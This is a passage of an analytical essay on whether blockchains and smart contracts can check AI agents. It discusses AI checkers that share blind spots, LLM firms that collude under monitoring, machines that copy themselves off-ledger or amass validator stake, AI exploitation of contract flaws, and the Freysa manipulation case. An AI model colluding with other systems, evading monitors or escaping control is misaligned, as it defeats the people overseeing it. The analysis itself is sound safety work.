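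Carlson concedes that the axioms do not seem to solve the case of a single AI with overwhelming power, which claim 4 is supposed to rule out. Carlson's proposed answer is for each generation of AI to sign a contract with its successor to carry on shared values. But if one generation ignores its contract, the only parties strong enough to object may be machines of the same generation.

*Decentralized Governance of AI Agents* (Chaffer, von Goins et al., 2024) proposes a global registry of AI agents called ETHOS (Ethical Technology and Holistic Oversight System). It would sort agents into four risk tiers. For example, it would ban mass surveillance agents, require audits and continuous monitoring for medical diagnosis agents, and let personal assistants certify themselves. A DAO of governments, developers, ethicists, auditors and users would vote on the rules, and experts' votes would count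 for more in their own fields. Oracles would report how agents perform, and validators would stake tokens on the accuracy of the reports. Smart contracts would then automatically impose penalties, such as freezing an agent's deployment.

ETHOS comes closer to a full check than Carlson's axioms because its voters could have different interests. Its weak point is enforcing a freeze. A smart contract can mark the agent as frozen in the registry, but the agent runs on somebody's server and stops only if the server's operator acts on the entry or a court makes the operator do so.

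In *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, Ruan (2026) objects to letting one agent plan a job, carry it out and judge the result, and proposes dividing these powers as a constitution does. Legislation sets the terms of the job in smart contracts, execution takes place inside protected hardware, and adjudication verifies the output before anyone can use it and refers disputes to a "Judicial DAO". The charity might have one agent write the spending rules, a second hire the builders and a third inspect the invoices.

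This removes an obvious conflict of interest. But the three agents could still run on the same model, or all earn tokens whose value rises when more jobs go through, and the inspector would have little reason or ability to object. The design comes from the NetX Foundation, which has its own token, $NETX. The working paper illustrates it with a hypothetical cross-border payment settlement and does not describe a deployed system. Ruan also says more theoretical work is needed on when participants would accept a DAO's decisions as legitimate.

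### When checkers make the same mistakes

Suppose each of the charity's five checkers misses 10% of bad payments. If their mistakes are independent, the probability that at least three miss the same one is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086.

If the five checkers' misses are independent, the panel would miss 0.86% of bad payments, far fewer than any one member. If all five have the same flaw, the panel misses 10%, and four of the checkers add nothing. If half of each checker's misses come from a blind spot that all five share and the other half are independent, the panel misses 5.1%. Adding a hundred more checkers with the same blind spot would not bring the figure below 5%.

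These figures assume that bad payments occur at random. An agent trying to steal will look for a blind spot and, once it finds one, can get every theft past the panel.

AI checkers share many of their mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine AI models from seven model families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. If the models had erred independently, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time on the main set of 1,000 pairs. It was right 72% of the time, about as often as the best single model. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

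Kohli expresses the loss as a number of effective votes. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *φ*, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical errors, the formula is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *φ*).

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding more similar models could not raise this number above about 2.6. The corresponding figure for human annotators was 5.8. The comparison favours the humans somewhat, since the "right" answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had said. On ambiguous sentences, the nine models may have agreed on a defensible reading that most people did not share.

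*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026) found the same pattern on questions with firmer answers. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the fifteen had the right answer, but voting could not identify which one.

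That last figure is a reason to give every checker a veto, since a bad payment would then get through only if all five missed it. But if each checker also wrongly objects to 5% of good payments, independently of the others, vetoes would block 23% of the charity's legitimate repairs, compared with about 0.1% under majority voting. Peterson and her co-authors were willing to accept this deadlock, but tenants waiting for a leaking roof to be fixed might not be.

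Better models may not be more independent checks on each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more, but so did accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Company names are also a poor guide to independence. In the first study, a Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had publicly described a direct connection.

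GenLayer is a blockchain whose validators run AI models and vote on questions that ordinary code cannot settle. Its design depends on validators erring independently. Its documentation cites Condorcet's jury theorem, which holds that under this condition a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, provided that each member is right more often than wrong. GenLayer's *Optimistic Democracy* describes a first panel of five randomly chosen validators, whose decision anyone can appeal to a larger panel. If the validators' errors were as correlated as those of Kohli's judges, five validators would be equivalent to 1.95 independent votes and fifty to 2.48, so an appeal would mostly repeat the first panel's mistakes.

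GenLayer's main application is an "Internet Court" for disputes between AI agents. Forbes Croatia's *AI agenti dobivaju vlastiti internetski sud* reports that GenLayer's founders want to serve people whose disputes are too small to justify hiring a lawyer, such as one over $10,000, and that the court's use is still limited. For such cases, a fallible panel of AI models that costs a few cents may well be better than nothing, but it would be a weak safeguard against a machine that had studied those models.

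A check that uses a different kind of evidence can do more than another opinion. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, had seven AI judges decide whether computer programs were correct, then replaced one judge's vote with the result of running some tests. Doing this only when the judges had split four to three raised the panel's accuracy from 82.4% to 85.6%. One vote cannot change the outcome when five or more judges agree, and 370 of the panel's 569 errors occurred in those cases. The tests alone were right 87.6% of the time, though the comparison favors them because they came from the same set of tests that defined the correct answer. For the charity, this suggests having someone inspect the roof and letting that person stop the payment without anyone else's agreement, instead of giving the inspection one vote in five.

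People are another source of independence. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 forecasting questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found an average error correlation of 0.77. For human forecasters, Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3. By Kohli's formula, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to 2.1. This advantage lasts only as long as people form their own opinions. A trustee who asks a chatbot whether an invoice looks right adds very little to a panel of chatbots. Spiro found no clear sign that AI had influenced the forecasts of a skilled online community, but the study was small and would probably have missed a modest effect.

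### Machines that cooperate

Checkers can also notice a bad act and let it pass because they gain from it. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested how readily AI systems cooperate against the interests of others. In a simulated market, two rival firms controlled by language models repeatedly decided how much of several goods to produce. Both could earn more by dividing the market between them. Without outside control, the firms colluded severely in half of 90 runs.

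A written ban did not reliably reduce collusion. In a third version, a program monitored the market for signs of coordination, imposed penalties under published rules, and recorded each step in an append-only log. Severe collusion fell to 5.6% of runs.

The result counts both for and against claim 4. Competing interests alone did not keep the machines from cooperating at the public's expense, so the charity's AI checkers might likewise come to approve whatever the agent orders if that brings them more work. Outside enforcement worked very well, but it had an easier task than enforcement at the charity would have. The collusion was visible in the market figures, while an agent and its checkers might coordinate without leaving a visible trace. The experiment also relied on one enforcement program that everyone had to accept, so it did not test whether spreading enforcement over many validators,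 as a blockchain does, would have improved anything.

### Machines that act elsewhere

A check restrains a machine only if the machine needs something the check controls. Some supporters imagine a future in which people do all their business on blockchains. In that future, a hostile AI would have to pay a fee for every step, and would either run out of money or move slowly enough for people to notice and cut it off.

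Fees are too low for that. At the October 2026 prices given earlier, a million plain transfers on Ethereum would cost between $5,000 and $26,000. Raising fees would burden honest users as much as the hostile machine.

An AI system also has no reason to run on the ledger. Thousands of computers repeat every step of a program on Ethereum, so Ethereum is far too slow and expensive for a large model. An agent's model runs on ordinary servers, and the agent uses the ledger mainly for payments. An agent that could pay for another server could copy itself there if its owner tried to restrict it. World of Weird Things' *when two bad ideas meet*, a critical article from 2019, points out that someone could build an AI that never joins the blockchain.

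Supporters can reply that such a copy would be powerless if everything it needed were on the ledger. But a few willing suppliers would be enough for it, so nearly every supplier of computing, data and labour would have to refuse business off the ledger, and they would lose money by refusing. Many people buy from companies whose owners they dislike because the goods are cheap and arrive on time. A machine that did excellent work at low prices would likewise find customers, including people who thought it dangerous. Even if each deal were small and harmless, the machine could accumulate a lot of resources.

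A blockchain may remove a check that already exists. Banks' identity requirements make it hard for a machine to hold money without a human partner. Blockchain accounts have no such requirements. Xu welcomes this, but it also lets a machine sell its services and pay people to do things in the physical world without anyone's permission.

Some harmful acts require no payment. The charity's agent could send tenants' personal records to a stranger without any validator seeing it. These checks work best for assets that exist only on the ledger. As long as the code and the keys are secure, the agent cannot take the $2 million without going through the contract, however capable it is.

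### If machines own most of the stake

Even a check that covers everything can fail if the machine being checked, alone or with other machines, gains control of the checkers. Finalizing a block on Ethereum takes two thirds of the stake, so validators with more than a third can prevent it for a time, and a group with two thirds can finalize blocks on its own.

Such a group still could not forge the charity's signature, but it could keep transactions out of the ledger, including the votes to cancel a payment. If the five checkers noticed the false invoice within an hour and the validators ignored their votes for the next 47 hours, the contract would release the money as written.

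Machines could reach that position without breaking any rule. Suppose they start with 5% of all wealth, human wealth grows by 5% a year, and each side's share of the stake matches its share of wealth.

| | Machine wealth grows 20% a year | Machine wealth grows 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Years until machines hold a third of the stake | 17 | 6 |
| Years until machines hold two thirds | 27 | 10 |

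The growth rates are invented, but the outcome depends only on machine wealth growing faster for long enough. Carlson notes that an AI might gain unlimited control by offering enough people a good bargain. Under the third axiom this would be moral, because nobody would have used force or fraud. Carlson also admits the definition does not deal with an AI that is extremely good at persuasion.

Owners of ether could refuse to sell, and a buyer who collected a large part of the supply would probably attract attention. That offers some protection against one careless machine. A more careful one could buy slowly through thousands of addresses. Some owners would sell anyway, because each gains from selling while everyone shares the loss of control.

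Peterson and her co-authors expect human labour to lose most or all of its economic value once machines surpass people at everything, which would leave capital as the only thing humans could offer in exchange. They therefore suggest an "Inheritance Day", when every living person would receive an equal share of the unclaimed resources of space. Trustees would release most of it gradually, so that people did not squander it before they had learned to manage it. Humans would start with a large stake, but to keep it they would have to save and invest about as well as the machines, and the machines would have to respect their property. Enforcing those property rights would depend on the same checks that the scheme is meant to support.

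The alternative is to give people votes that do not depend on wealth. The charity's contract could require a trustee's signature for every large payment, however rich the agent became, and a DAO could give one vote to each verified person. This approach needs reliable proof of who is human and validators who keep recording the human votes.

### What a delay is worth

Defenders of claim 4 can accept much of this and still argue that partial checks give people time to intervene. Without a limit, the charity's agent could empty the fund in a single transaction. With a limit of $20,000 a day, stealing the full $2 million would take 100 days. If a trustee reviews the accounts every week and can stop the agent, the charity loses at most about $140,000. The limit works even if the trustee doesn't know how the agent makes decisions, and the agent can't use persuasion to get around it.

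Several weak checks of different kinds can also provide stronger protection together. A thief who must deceive a building inspector, stay under the spending limit and get past the AI panel has to plan for all three at once, and each one adds a chance of being caught. Such checks are therefore worth using with today's agents, most of which fail through error or manipulation and have no plan to seize power.

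The value of a delay depends on what people do with it. A week is enough for a trustee to discover a false invoice and replace the agent. A delay against machines that become richer and more capable every month helps only if people improve their defences faster than the machines improve. Otherwise the same conflict comes later, when the humans are weaker.

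## Reliability: faulty code, deceived agents and weakened cryptography

The charity's spending limit and 48-hour delay are written in a contract's code. They protect the $2 million only if the code enforces them, which is an assumption of claim 5. The code may contain a mistake, and even if it doesn't, someone may deceive or take over the agent that gives the contract orders. Someone could also forge the signatures that prove who gave an order if the mathematics behind them is weak.

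### How a small mistake drains a fund

*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sorted 541 real attacks on smart contracts by the mistake that made each possible. Accounting errors, where the contract miscounts who owns what, made up 32%. In another 23%, the contract relied on a price that the attacker could distort. Most of the rest came from missing checks on who may call a function or what input it accepts. The remaining 9% were reentrancy attacks, in which the caller starts a second withdrawal before the contract has recorded the first. The 2016 attack on The DAO used this flaw.

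An accounting error can be as small as rounding a number the wrong way. Suppose several charities keep their savings in one contract, which holds 2,000 coins and has issued 100 shares, each worth 20 coins. A charity that withdraws 39 coins should give up 39/20 = 1.95 shares, but the contract can only cancel whole shares. If the programmer chose to round up, the contract cancels two shares, and the other 98 are worth 1,961/98 = 20.01 coins each. If the programmer chose to round down, the contract cancels only one, so the charity receives 39 coins for a share worth 20, and the other 99 shares lose 19 coins in total.

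Smart contracts count in tiny fractions of a coin, so one rounding error usually costs almost nothing, but a program can repeat the error many times. Xiao, Killian and colleagues (2025) report that in November 2025 an attacker took more than $120 million from Balancer, a trading service that runs on smart contracts, by exploiting the direction in which it rounded.

Faulty contracts account for many thefts but probably not for most of the money stolen. The 541 attacks that Huang and colleagues collected took place from 2020 to 2026 and earned the attackers about $1.1 billion. One attack accounted for $513 million, and the median was $49,000. Cryptocurrency thefts of all kinds came to $2.9 billion in nearly 150 incidents in 2025 alone, according to The Straits Times' *Gone in 20 minutes, how the biggest heist in crypto history unfolded* (2026). On 29 October 2026, thieves took $6.3 billion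 from the exchange Binance, more than twice the 2025 total. They got in through the company's own systems, not through a flaw in a contract. These figures are only roughly comparable with Huang and colleagues' total, because their list of attacks is incomplete.

### AI systems as attackers

In the blockchain proposal, code is meant to constrain AI agents, which have become very good at finding mistakes in code. Under claim 1, the historian only has to understand the escrow contract, but her agent may understand it better than she does, or better than the contract's programmer did.

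Xiao and colleagues measured this ability with SCONE-bench, a test they built in a project with Anthropic from 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. For each contract, an AI agent receives the source code, a private copy of the blockchain from a chosen moment, a million coins and an hour to work. It succeeds if it gains at least 0.1 coins. Ten models, with eight tries each, together broke 207 of the contracts and took $550.1 million in simulated money. Some of these attacks may have been described in the models' training data. Of the 34 contracts attacked after that data ended, three models broke 19, worth up to $4.6 million.

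All of those contracts had a known flaw, so the researchers also tried two models on 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. Each model found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. One flaw was in a function that estimates a user's reward. The developers had forgotten to mark it as read-only, so every request for an estimate credited the user with extra tokens. A real attacker used the other flaw four days after the models found it.

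The search with GPT-5, one of the models, cost $3,476 and barely broke even. It cost $1.22 per contract and found one flaw in about 1,400 contracts, so a flaw had to be worth around $1,740 to cover the cost of finding it. If searching became ten times cheaper, contracts holding a few hundred dollars would be worth attacking. Many jobs that people might give to agents involve sums of about that size, which so far have been too small to be worth attacking.

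In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026), Cheng, Lucas and colleagues repeated the test with 12 attacks from 2026. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations, succeeded on all 12 and took $35 million in simulation, about $15 million more than the next-best model.

OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes a test of how well models find, repair and exploit flaws. OpenAI built it with Paradigm, an investment firm, from 117 flaws that human auditors had found. The best model exploited 71% of the flaws it was tested on, while GPT-5, released about six months earlier, exploited 33.3%. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* gives the top scores for finding and repairing flaws. The table shows the best score in each test.

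| Test | Where the flaws came from | Found | Exploited | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVMbench, February 2026 | 40 audits | 45.6% | 71.0% | 41.5% |
| Re-test by Peng and colleagues, March 2026 | 22 new thefts | 65% | 0% | Not tested |
| SCONE-bench update, May 2026 | 12 new thefts | Not scored | 100% | Not tested |
| CyberChainBench, June 2026 | Thefts since 2020 | 37.5% | 43.7% | 23.4% |

The scores for exploitation range from 0% to 100% mainly because the tests demand different things. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) required agents to look up the state of the blockchain, obtain the tokens they needed and complete a profitable theft without hints, and all 110 attempts failed. SCONE-bench supplies the balances and the starting money, and its latest version also used a stronger model. CyberChainBench identifies the faulty function for the agents, and its 43.7% is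 the average share of the real thief's profit that they captured. The EVMbench score may be too high or too low, because the security firm OpenZeppelin (2026) found that the benchmark includes at least four flaws that auditors had labelled severe but that nobody could exploit in practice.

In both tests that included all three tasks, models did worst at repairs. A repair in CyberChainBench has to stop the original theft and let ordinary transactions through. Gemini 3.1 Pro's repairs stopped the theft in 98.9% of cases, but only 1.1% of them also left legitimate users able to use the contract. Even a perfect repair could not have been applied after deployment to 388 of the 541 robbed contracts, because they had no mechanism for replacing the code. Swan counted this permanence as an advantage, because a machine could not rewrite the contract that bound it, but it also prevents people from correcting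 errors they discover, such as rounding in the wrong direction.

Defenders can act first by running the same models on a contract before putting any money into it, which costs a few dollars. Six of the 22 thefts in Peng and colleagues' test exploited flaws that all or nearly all of the agents noticed, so a scan before launch might well have prevented them. But a defender has to find every serious flaw, because an attacker needs only one, and OpenAI observed that its agents sometimes stopped looking after finding one problem.

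When many deals reuse one contract, thousands of clients can share the cost of examining it, as argued under claim 1, but a thief who finds a flaw in it can rob all of them. On one SCONE-bench problem, GPT-5 took $1.12 million, while Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million because it also looked for every other place where the same weakness occurred.

### Proving that a contract does what it should

A smart contract may still contain a flaw however many scans it passes. A mathematical proof can cover every possible input at once. Proof is the best answer to the worry that clever machines will find flaws people missed, because even a very intelligent attacker can't find an exception to a true theorem.

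Until recently such proofs took experts so long that few contracts had them. Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou (2026), in *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens*, had AI agents write them. Ethereum's computers run bytecode, a list of elementary instructions that a program called a compiler produces from the programmer's source code. Compilers can make mistakes, so the researchers' method checks the bytecode itself. A script uses the source code to draft a specification, a readable description of what each function does. An AI agent completes the specification and compares its results with the bytecode's on sample inputs. The agent then writes a proof that the two agree on every possible call, using Lean, the proof-checking language introduced under claim 2. Lean rejects any proof with a gap in it, so nobody has to trust the agent.

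The agents completed proofs for 35 contracts in use, including core parts of Uniswap, Compound and Morpho, which handle trading and lending. The researchers timed nine of the proofs in detail. Each took the agent between 6 and 35 hours of work, and four needed no human help after the first instruction. When the programmers of one contract changed its source code, an agent repaired the proof in under 2 hours, compared with 18 for the original.

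Smart contracts are unusually well suited to formal proof. Ethereum limits their size to 24 kilobytes, and the bytecode at an address normally doesn't change, so one proof lasts for the contract's lifetime. A standard escrow contract used by a million agents would need only one proof.

The proof doesn't show that the specification is right. If the charities' contract rounds down, a specification drafted from its source code will probably round down too, and the proof will go through. To catch the error, someone has to state what the contract is meant to do, for example that no withdrawal may reduce the value of each remaining share. An attempt to prove this would fail, because one withdrawal lowers that value from 20 coins to 1,961/99, or about 19.81. Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou did prove a property of this kind for a simple token, that the recorded total always equals the sum of everyone's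 balances. For most contracts, nobody has a complete list of such properties. As with FlashProve's proofs, someone has to check the statement being proved, and *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) adds that in cryptography this often takes human experts.

The proof also doesn't cover some failures. The method doesn't model fees, so it accepts a function that always runs out of gas. A refund that can never complete would pass, and the historian's 50 dollars could stay in escrow permanently. Following the specification also doesn't protect a contract if the specification relies on a market price that an attacker has distorted. *Neuroforger* (2026) lists attacks on economic mechanisms and on transaction order among the reasons why rigorous contract verification is still extremely difficult in practice.

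These gaps are manageable for a small escrow contract because its desired properties fit on a page: the money, minus the agreed fee, goes only to the agent or back to the client, and a refund is available after the deadline. A charter for relations between humans and machines would need a specification that nobody knows how to write.

### Valid orders for the wrong payment

Even a contract whose code has been proved correct cannot detect a mistake by the agent that issued a payment order, so it still pays out if the order is properly signed.

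Freysa was an AI agent that guarded a pot of money in a public game in November 2024. It was instructed not to release the money under any circumstances. Anyone could pay a fee to send it a message, and most of each fee went into the pot. The fee started at $10 and rose to about $450. Freysa refused 481 times. In the 482nd message, a player convinced it that its function for releasing money was for receiving it, and then offered to contribute $100. Freysa called the function to accept the contribution, and the player received the whole pot, about $47,000.

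Freysa had refused 99.8% of the messages. That would be a very good record for a chatbot, but it is a poor one when nothing else protects the money. If each message had an independent 1 in 500 chance of succeeding, the probability that at least one of 482 would succeed is 62%. The players could also read each other's failed attempts and learn from them. Rising fees deterred them less than one might expect, because the fees also increased the prize.

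In February 2026, a software developer set up an agent called Lobstar Wilde to trade cryptocurrency and post about it online. It lost money without much of a trick. A stranger asked it for 4 SOL, a few hundred dollars in the Solana blockchain's currency, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent decided to give him some of its own tokens and sent about 52 million, roughly 5% of all that existed. Lower estimates put their market value at around $250,000, though the stranger reportedly got only about $40,000 because there were so few buyers. The developer said a crash had wiped out the agent's memory of what its wallet contained. The ledger recorded the transfer correctly, and nobody could reverse it.

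The AIxbt case of March 2025 looks similar but has a different cause. AIxbt, an agent that comments on cryptocurrency markets, sent 55.5 ether, then worth about $106,000, to a stranger. According to its maintainer, an intruder had got into the control panel that people used to run the agent and placed two instructions there; nobody had talked the model into the transfer. A better model would not have prevented this. Better security for the control panel might have, though it would not have helped Freysa.

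The largest thefts of the past two years resemble the AIxbt theft. In February 2025, attackers took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, around half of that year's losses. They had tampered with the web page where Bybit's staff approved transfers, so the staff saw a routine payment and signed an order that gave away control of the wallet. The wallet was a contract from Safe, one of the projects whose code Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou's agents later proved correct, but that proof would not have prevented the theft.

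Cyprus Mail's *Binance $6.3bn hack explained* (2026) reports that the attackers reached the system that authorises payments at Binance. A lawyer quoted there compares this to hijacking "the system that tells the vault to release money". According to the company's account in EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026), a tampered download, a fake recruitment process and Binance's internal AI tools helped the attackers reach its wallet engineers' devices. If an AI assistant can read a company's files and run commands for staff, an intruder can use it to do the same.

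Supporters of the proposal can fairly argue that these losses are a reason to use contracts more. Lobstar Wilde could sign away everything it owned. If its tokens had been in a contract that released at most 1% of them a day, the same mistake would have cost about $2,500. The charity could allow payments only to builders whom a trustee had approved, so a stranger who deceived the agent would still get nothing. Neither rule requires anyone to understand the model, but both must be impossible to change from the agent's own control panel, or an intruder like AIxbt's can raise the limit first.

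*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) extends the idea by having agents prove that the calls they make meet the contract's obligations. Lean can handle routine arithmetic, and an AI prover can attempt the harder cases. A deceived agent could then not make a payment that breaks the stated rules, because no valid proof of it would exist. It could still make any bad payment that the rules allow, and they would allow payment of the charity's false $300,000 invoice unless they included a condition about roofs.

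### If signatures could be forged

All of these protections depend on nobody being able to work out a private key from the public one. As far as is publicly known, this is infeasible on today's computers. Bitcoin and Ethereum both use elliptic curves to derive the public key from the private one. Someone who could reverse that calculation could sign as the historian, the agent or all of the charity's trustees. The validators would accept the forged orders and the contracts would carry them out.

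AI has made this possibility less remote. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had independently found flaws in some widely used internet cryptography. The flaws are in the mathematics itself and were there from the start. The companies say the flaws pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers. They told the US government, restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods.

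The National Security Agency (NSA), the US intelligence agency responsible for codes, had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research, according to a New York Times report cited in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). According to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, the agency asked them to leave such work to small teams that coordinate closely with it. The article also quotes Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who confirmed a new and valid discovery and said there was no immediate danger. In their statement, the companies do not announce a pause, and they argue that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from finding the same things.

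The statement does not name the affected algorithms or say how much computing an attack would take. Nothing made public so far shows that anyone can forge a Bitcoin or Ethereum signature. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer quoted in Mint's *Crypto crisis deepens as Bitcoin fails to offer refuge*, thinks the authorities would have handled the announcement differently if cryptocurrencies were in immediate danger. His inference is reasonable, but he bases it on officials' behaviour, not on the mathematics.

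Anthropic's published results do not affect these signatures. In July 2026, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. On 30 November the company announced a quantum method for attacking lattice-based cryptography, the mathematics behind two of the new standards. Financial Watch's *Bitcoin Unaffected by Anthropic Encryption Finding, Researchers Say* (2026) explains that neither Bitcoin nor Ethereum uses lattices, and that at current key sizes the method is much slower than existing attacks.

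If elliptic-curve signatures failed, every owner of assets on a blockchain would need a new kind of key and would have to move assets to it while the old signature still proved ownership. Ethereum's validators also sign their votes with elliptic curves, so its consensus would need a new signature scheme. Contracts that check signatures themselves, and zero-knowledge proofs built on the same curves, would also have to change, but many contracts have no mechanism for this. Outside the ledger, signed payment authorisations, oracle reports and agents' credentials would have to change wherever they use elliptic curves.

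Agents would be more exposed than many human savers because a working agent makes payments all day, and the first outgoing payment from an address reveals its public key. Before that payment, only a hash of the key is public, which gives some protection.

The hashes that link the blocks do not depend on elliptic curves, so the ledger can still show that a signature existed before anyone could have forged it. Such a signature remains good evidence. The historian could still prove that she had paid for her index in 2026, whereas an old signed file on her own computer would prove little.

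Replacements exist, but their signatures are much larger. An elliptic-curve signature takes about 64 bytes, while the smallest in NIST's main lattice-based standard takes 2,420 and the smallest in its hash-based standard takes 7,856. Bitcoin's developers are studying hash-based signatures. Unless developers can compress them, larger signatures would mean fewer transactions per block or much more data for every computer to store. Either would be hardest on the tiny payments that agents are supposed to make.

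Time may also be short. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Researcher Flags AI Risk to Bitcoin, Ethereum Security* (2026) reports that Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation has warned that AI could make an attack with ordinary computers possible in 2027 or 2028. Ethereum's upgrades are due in mid-2028. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to the new standards by the middle of 2027, but unlike Ethereum, each company can order its staff to make the change.

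Some owners will never move their assets, because they have died or lost their keys. Hindustan Times' *AI Cryptography Breakthroughs Spark Fears of a Bitcoin Doomsday* values the early bitcoins of the currency's anonymous inventor at around $100 billion and describes them as especially vulnerable. The other users could leave such coins for whoever first learns to forge the signatures, or change the rules so that the old keys no longer work. Changing the rules would also take property from owners who were only slow to move their coins.

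## Who may change the rules: consent, amendment and emergency stops

If Bitcoin's users disabled old keys, owners who had not yet moved their coins would want to know what gave the others the right to do so. Claim 5 is that people can correct a blockchain's rules by legitimate means. Whether they can depends on both the technology and what makes a change legitimate, which is the subject of social contract theory.

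### Four tests

*Governance in Blockchain Technologies & Social Contract Theories* (Reijers, O'Brolcháin and Haynes, 2016) explains that social contract theorists imagine people in an initial situation, usually one without a government, and work out what they would agree to. The theorists assume that these people are roughly equal, rational and autonomous.

Thomas Hobbes thought that people without a government could not rely on each other's promises and would live in constant danger of war, so they had good reason to submit to a ruler. Jean-Jacques Rousseau believed that private property and money had corrupted society, and he wanted citizens to make their own laws. John Rawls asked what terms people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their gender, race or class. Reijers and his co-authors leave out John Locke, who wrote more than the others about consent. Locke thought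 that a government holds its power in trust for the people, who may replace it if it betrays them.

| | Who is a party? | What counts as consent? | Who may amend the terms? | Who can leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbes (1651) | Every subject, but not the ruler | Submission, even out of fear | The ruler | Nobody, as long as the ruler protects them |
| Locke (1689) | Free adults | An express promise, or tacit acceptance | The people, if the government betrays its trust | Those who accepted only tacitly |
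| Rousseau (1762) | Every citizen | A unanimous founding agreement | The citizens, at any time | Any citizen, except to escape a duty |
| Rawls (1971) | People with a sense of justice and aims of their own | What they would choose behind the veil | Citizens, within the agreed principles | Not a condition |

Reijers and colleagues found that Ethereum's supporters use "the social contract" differently, to mean the shared ledger and its rules, and that individual smart contracts depend on those rules. The comparison with Hobbes partly holds, since a ledger also lets people who distrust each other make agreements. But the technology only checks, stores and enforces an agreement, and people still have to consent to it.

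Anyone with a key, human or machine, can use Ethereum, and using it could count as tacit consent to its rules. The philosopher John Locke held that even a traveller on the highway consents to the local laws while he is there. David Hume objected in 1748 that staying is weak evidence of consent when leaving is too hard. In his example, a man carried aboard a ship asleep does not accept the captain's authority merely because he doesn't jump into the sea.

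The historian can still pay by bank transfer, so her use of the ledger is a real choice. In the future Swan imagines, humans and machines alike might need the network for identity and trade. This conflicts with claim 3, because reputation controls a machine only if the machine cannot do without the network, and in that case using it is poor evidence of consent.

### Whether an AI can consent

Hobbes ruled out covenants with animals because they cannot understand an offer and so cannot accept it. Current AI agents pass that test easily, since they can explain, dispute and negotiate a contract's terms. But social contract theory also assumes that the parties are autonomous, and an agent's developer largely determines what the agent will accept.

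Human consent counts even though people do not choose their upbringing, but developers have far more control over a model than parents have over a child. A developer can train many versions of a model and release the one most willing to accept the terms. An agent's acceptance would mean more if the people who trained it had no stake in the terms, and if the same agent turned down unfair terms in tests.

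It is also unclear whom an acceptance binds. Suppose a model accepts a ten-year agreement and its developer replaces it after six months. The new model signs with the same key, so the ledger treats it as the same party, although it never accepted the agreement. A company stays bound when its directors and staff change because the law defines it as a continuing party. A key does not define such a party, since many models can use it in succession and one model can use thousands of keys.

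Following Rawls, one could do without actual consent and ask which terms a person would choose if she did not know whether she would be a human or an AI. Her answer depends on whether things can go well or badly for an AI. If they can, she would insist on some protection for AI systems, perhaps against deletion for convenience; otherwise, she could choose whatever suits humans. Nobody knows whether things can go well or badly for present systems, and a smart contract cannot settle the question.

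In a more modest version of the proposal, close to Gong's, only the agents' principals are parties, so the contract is an agreement among humans about how to use machines. It still has to be justified to everyone it affects, including the charity's tenants, who did not choose the contract but whose records the agent handles.

### Bargains between unequal parties

Hobbes observed that even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by stealth or with help from others, which gives everyone a reason to make peace. In 1751 Hume imagined rational creatures that lived among humans but were too weak ever to make anyone feel their resentment. He thought people ought to treat these creatures gently but would owe them no justice, and that the creatures could own nothing. If machines become much stronger than people, humans will be in the position of those creatures.

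The philosopher David Gauthier, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), tried to derive moral rules from bargains between self-interested people. In simple cases, the two sides split the gain from cooperation equally under his theory. Suppose a human alone produces 10, a machine alone produces 90, and together they produce 120. Cooperation adds 20 and each gets half, so the human ends up with 20 and the machine with 100. Suppose instead that the machine could seize the human's 10 but would lose 2 in doing so. Without an agreement, it would have 98 and the human nothing. If they bargain from there, cooperation adds 22 and the human gets only 11.

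Gauthier rejects a starting point that rests on coercion, because a bargain that people accept under threat lasts only while the threat does. His example is a story about masters who free their slaves on condition that the slaves keep serving them voluntarily. Both sides seem to gain, since the masters no longer have to pay for guards and the slaves are no longer beaten. But once the guards are gone, the former slaves stop serving because they have no reason to continue.

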